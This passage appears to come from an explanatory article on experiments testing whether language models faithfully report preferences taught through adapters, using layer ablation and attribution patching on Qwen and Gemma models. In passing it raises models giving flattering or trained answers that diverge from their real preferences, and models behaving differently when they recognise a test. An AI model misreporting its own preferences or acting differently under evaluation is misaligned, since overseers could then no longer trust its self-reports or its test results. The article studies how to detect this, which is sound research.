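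All five models learned to choose by the weights the researchers were teaching, which correlated at about 0.9 with the weights fitted to the models' choices. Before training, every model except the smallest reported its weights better than chance, probably because common sense guided both its choices and its reports. As training replaced the common-sense preferences with random ones, the models' reports stopped matching their choices, and only the 32-billion-parameter model's reports began to match them again.

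Atkinson and colleagues then looked for better training settings for the largest model. The table shows two checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

| Checkpoint | Correlation of choices with the taught weights | Correlation of reports with the choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The choices improved far too little to explain how much the reports improved. At checkpoint 1000, a model that reported the taught weights perfectly would already have scored 0.82 in the right-hand column. If the checkpoint numbers count training steps, the model had seen about 320 choices per character by the first checkpoint and 960 by the second. A developer who looked only at the model's choices could easily have stopped training at the first checkpoint, when it already chose well but still reported its weights poorly.

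These results apply to answers given without reasoning. When the researchers let the same checkpoints reason, the early collapse in the reports didn't appear. The model may have worked out its preferences by imagining choices, or reasoning may have brought both its choices and its reports back in line with common sense.

The effect of model size is also unclear. None of the training examples contained a report, but the researchers chose the largest model's settings partly by how accurate its reports were after 2,000 steps. They didn't describe a similar search for the smaller Qwen models, which might also have done better with other settings.

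The result partly replicated in a second model family, Google's Gemma 4. Across 15 training runs on a small model and one with 31 billion parameters, only runs on the larger model combined choice accuracy of at least 0.9 with report faithfulness of at least 0.8. The other runs with accurate choices all had a faithfulness of 0.3 or less. So size seems to help, but a large model can still learn to choose accurately without being able to report its preferences. In each Gemma run, the reports either improved along with the choices or stayed poor, so the late jump may be peculiar to Qwen.

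### Where the adapters store the preferences

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. This suggests why a model might act on a preference it can't report. If training stored the preference in a layer that comes after the layers that put preferences into words, the preference can still affect the choice but not the report.

To find out which layers held the information, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapters from the 64 layers of Qwen3-32B step by step, once starting from the first layer and once from the last. After each removal, they measured how well the choices and reports still matched the taught weights. A sharp drop means the layers whose adapters they had just removed were important. In the faithful checkpoint, the drop came five or six layers earlier than in the unfaithful one. A faithful Gemma model also stored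 its preferences in early layers.

The faithful Qwen checkpoint also had more training, so that comparison alone can't show that storing preferences in earlier layers makes reports accurate. To control where preferences were stored, the researchers took Qwen3-14B, which couldn't report its preferences after ordinary training, and trained adapters in only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. The model still learned to choose fairly well, with correlations of at least 0.75, and its reports became much more accurate.

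Training fewer layers also means training fewer parameters, so the researchers ran the reverse experiment, training only later layers. The reports never became accurate. This makes which layers are trained a much better explanation than how many parameters are trained. It also means that 14 billion parameters are enough for fairly faithful reports if training stores the preferences in the right layers.

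The layer experiments may also help explain why, after training, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had *negative* faithfulness, meaning that their reports tended to run opposite to their choices. The correlation would have been near zero if the models had guessed, relied on common sense (the weights were random), or left out the minus signs (positive and negative weights were equally likely). The reports must therefore have contained some information about the preferences, but in a distorted form.

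Atkinson and colleagues speculate that later layers store preferences in a form that leads to these reversed reports, and that small models have only this form. Their own reverse experiment doesn't quite fit this explanation, because when they trained only the second half of the 14-billion-parameter model or less, its reports were unrelated to its choices. The scores became negative only when the training also included some of the layers between the 6th and the 20th. They describe the negative scores as unexplained.

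### Measuring whether two tasks use the same parts

The layer experiments show roughly where a preference is, but a choice and a report could use different parameters in the same layer. A finer comparison requires estimating how much each part of the adapter contributes to each task.

Guo and colleagues compared answers with explanations by activation patching, which is slow for models with many parts because it tests them one at a time. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each part by how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in that part. Nanda (2023) calculates in *Attribution Patching* that this could be about 30,000 times faster for one older model. He recommends it for finding hypotheses to check with slower methods.

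The slope can be misleading. If a model already puts all its probability on answer A, a tiny change to one part has no effect, even if removing that part would switch the answer to B. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reduces this problem by averaging the slope over several points between the two states. Atkinson and colleagues did much the same by turning an adapter up from zero to full strength in seven steps.

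They needed models that made similar choices but differed in the accuracy of their reports. They started with the two checkpoints of Qwen3-32B and used a much smaller adapter to teach each one a new character's preferences, with the same examples for both. They kept 32 pairs in which both models chose accurately but faithfulness was above 0.9 for the late checkpoint's model and below 0.3 for the early checkpoint's. Training the small adapters took only 24 steps, so the late checkpoint could learn a new character's preferences and report them almost immediately.

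For each model, the researchers estimated how much every part of the small adapter contributed to the choice between A and B, and to the numbers in the report. They compared the two lists with cosine similarity:

$$\text{similarity}=\frac{\sum_i c_i r_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i c_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2}}$$

Here $c_i$ is the importance of part $i$ for choices and $r_i$ is its importance for reports. Suppose an adapter has three parts, with importances of 4, 1 and 0 for choices. If their importances for reports are 8, 2 and 0, the similarity is 1, because the proportions are the same. If their importances for reports are instead 0, 2 and 8, the similarity is 0.06.

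| | Faithful models | Unfaithful models |
|---|---|---|
| Most important layer for choices | 38 | 49 |
| Most important layer for reports | 38 | 38 |
| Average similarity | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Standard deviation of similarity | 0.26 | 0.10 |

Reports depended most on layer 38 in both groups, but the unfaithful models' choices depended most on layer 49. Information at layer 49 would come too late to affect the report, which fits the earlier explanation well.

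The difference in average similarity was 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.36). It was still 0.21 for ten random pairs that didn't have to meet the accuracy and contrast requirements. The result depended on averaging over several steps. With one step instead of seven, the difference was only 0.06 and could have been chance, but with four or more it stayed between 0.26 and 0.31.

The scores vary too much to judge a single model. If the scores in both groups followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen faithful model would have a higher similarity than a randomly chosen unfaithful one about 82% of the time. Atkinson and colleagues say that their method distinguishes groups rather than individual models. They suggest that a faithful model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", a model whose accurate reports don't depend on the process behind its choices.

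### Using one task's parts for the other

Similar importance scores don't prove that two tasks share a mechanism. Hanna and colleagues found that two methods could pick out much the same parts of a model, yet the parts picked by one could reproduce the model's behaviour better than those picked by the other. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a way to flag importance estimates that may be unreliable, then use a more compute-intensive calculation to check and correct only those.

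Atkinson and colleagues therefore tested their scores by intervening. They ranked the adapter's matrices by their importance for one task, switched on only the top $k$, and ran the model on the other task. If choices and reports use the same matrices, the ones that matter most for choices should also restore most of the adapter's effect on reports. They measured the share of the effect that returned as

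$$1-\frac{D_k}{D_0}$$

where $D_k$ is the divergence between the model's predictions with the full adapter and with only $k$ matrices, and $D_0$ is the same divergence with none. If $D_0$ is 2 and ten matrices reduce it to 0.5, those ten restore 75% of the effect.

Faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices than unfaithful ones to restore the same share. This comparison is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the similarity scores, because it measures what the matrices do.

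But the size of that advantage probably overstates how much the tasks share. Randomly chosen matrices also restored more of the effect in the faithful models. Atkinson and colleagues see this as a further sign of sharing, but random matrices are chosen without any information about the other task. They could restore more just because the faithful adapters spread their effect over more matrices. The relevant measure is how much more of the effect the selected matrices restore than random ones within each group.

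A more serious limitation is that the 64 models come from only two checkpoints. Every faithful model includes the late checkpoint and every unfaithful model includes the early one, so anything else that changed between the checkpoints could also have changed the similarity. The confidence interval accounts for variation between characters, but not between pairs of checkpoints.

The researchers avoided this problem in a smaller analysis of the early checkpoint alone. Its reports were much more accurate for some of the 100 characters than for others, and similarity tended to be higher where the reports were more accurate. The correlation was only 0.197, with a confidence interval from 0.006 to 0.375, so similarity accounts for about 4% of the variation in accuracy. The researchers call this result a "sign of life". The case for comparing computations is promising, but so far it depends mostly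 on one contrast in one model.

### What a shared computation can show

Even a perfect result wouldn't show what the choice and the report share. Both might draw on a stored fact about the character, such as Bourne's love of long hoses. The report then wouldn't depend on a separate statement that could become outdated when the choices change. But sharing a stored fact wouldn't show that the model observes itself choosing, so it would remain unclear whether the model meets Singh and colleagues' condition of second-order computation.

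Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, studied simpler preferences by training models to take risks or write insecure code. The models then described themselves accordingly, even though the training contained no self-descriptions. A single steering vector, which is a fixed set of numbers added to the model's activity, reproduced nearly all of this effect. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that training with LoRA often amounts to adding such a vector, which pushes the model towards a general concept.

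A push towards "risk" could make a model choose gambles and also describe itself as risk-seeking. The choice and the report would then have the same cause, but the report wouldn't need to draw on any information about how the model chooses. This explanation is less likely for 100 characters with different weights, because a vector that made every character prefer noise would be wrong for about half of them. It could fit the small adapters in the similarity test better, since each of them teaches only one character.

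A shared computation doesn't guarantee an accurate number, either. Atkinson and colleagues say that high similarity is sufficient evidence of faithfulness, but this goes beyond what they tested. A model might start from the $400 that drives its choices and still report a more flattering figure. The small Qwen models with reversed reports would be a good test. If their similarity were high, the measure would detect whether a report depends on the preferences but not whether it is correct.

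### From taught preferences to a model's own

All of these experiments used preferences that the researchers had added for fictional characters, with five attributes whose effects are added together. Nobody has yet used the method on a trade-off that a model acquired in ordinary training. An obvious obstacle is that the method works by turning an adapter up from zero, and a model whose choices have always implied that a warning is worth $400 has no adapter for that trade-off.

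Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, may have found a partial substitute. They had two ordinarily trained models choose between thousands of pairs of tasks, and looked for a direction in each model's internal activity that predicts which tasks it favours. The predictions correlated with the preferences at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. In Gemma, shifting the activity for one task along this direction and the activity for the other task against it could change how often the model chose the first task from about 1% to 99%. The same approach had no comparable effect in Qwen.

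A researcher could change a model's choices in this way and see whether its stated preferences change too. To test an exchange rate, the researcher would need to find a direction that changes the weight on people or money, then check whether the stated rate changes as much as the rate implied by the choices. A direction that only makes one option more attractive would leave the implied rate the same. In the leak example, adding 0.8 to the weighted sum for paying would raise the break-even cost by $400, from $1,200 to $1,600 for three people and from $4,000 to $4,400 for ten, but each additional person would still be worth $400.

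The intervention could also affect the report directly, for instance by making the model give larger numbers. To rule this out, the researcher could check that the model's answers to unrelated questions, such as what a typical company would pay, stay the same.

Asking a model to report on its internal state can shift the measures of that state. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, had eight models rate states such as happiness and interest from 0 to 9, and compared the ratings with internal measures of those states. Among model-state pairs with a significant positive link between the two, the measure explained 2% of the variation in the ratings when taken before the question and about 14% when taken after it. Even a question about the length of the last response shifted the measures considerably, which is another reason to keep choices and reports in separate conversations. The ratings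 also often followed the measure of a different state more closely than that of the state in the question. A test of exchange rates should therefore also check that a report about people and money shares more computation with choices about people and money than with other choices.

A wrong report might also come from a part of the model that controls what it says. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, altered a model's activity at one of ten places in a text and asked it to identify the place. They found one small group of components that affects whether the model reports a change, and another that helps select the place. They could suppress the report by intervening on the first group, even while the second supplied the location. If something similar happens with values, a model could have the information to state its exchange rate and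 still give the answer its developers trained it to give.

Researchers would need to know how often the method is wrong before relying on it for a single report. They could collect many trade-offs that models learned in ordinary training, use only the internal evidence to predict which stated rates are accurate, and then check the predictions against the models' choices. The test would need many separately trained models, including some whose reports are wrong in a consistent direction.

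Even then, the method has a limitation that matters especially for exchange rates. To find out which parts of a model produce its choices, a researcher has to make it choose, and can usually calculate the rate from those choices without examining the model's internals. Examining them would help most when test choices may not represent the ones that matter, because the real situation is rare or the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The researcher would then have to show that the computation behind the report also drives choices in the real situation, which no experiment on hotel rooms or washing machines can show.
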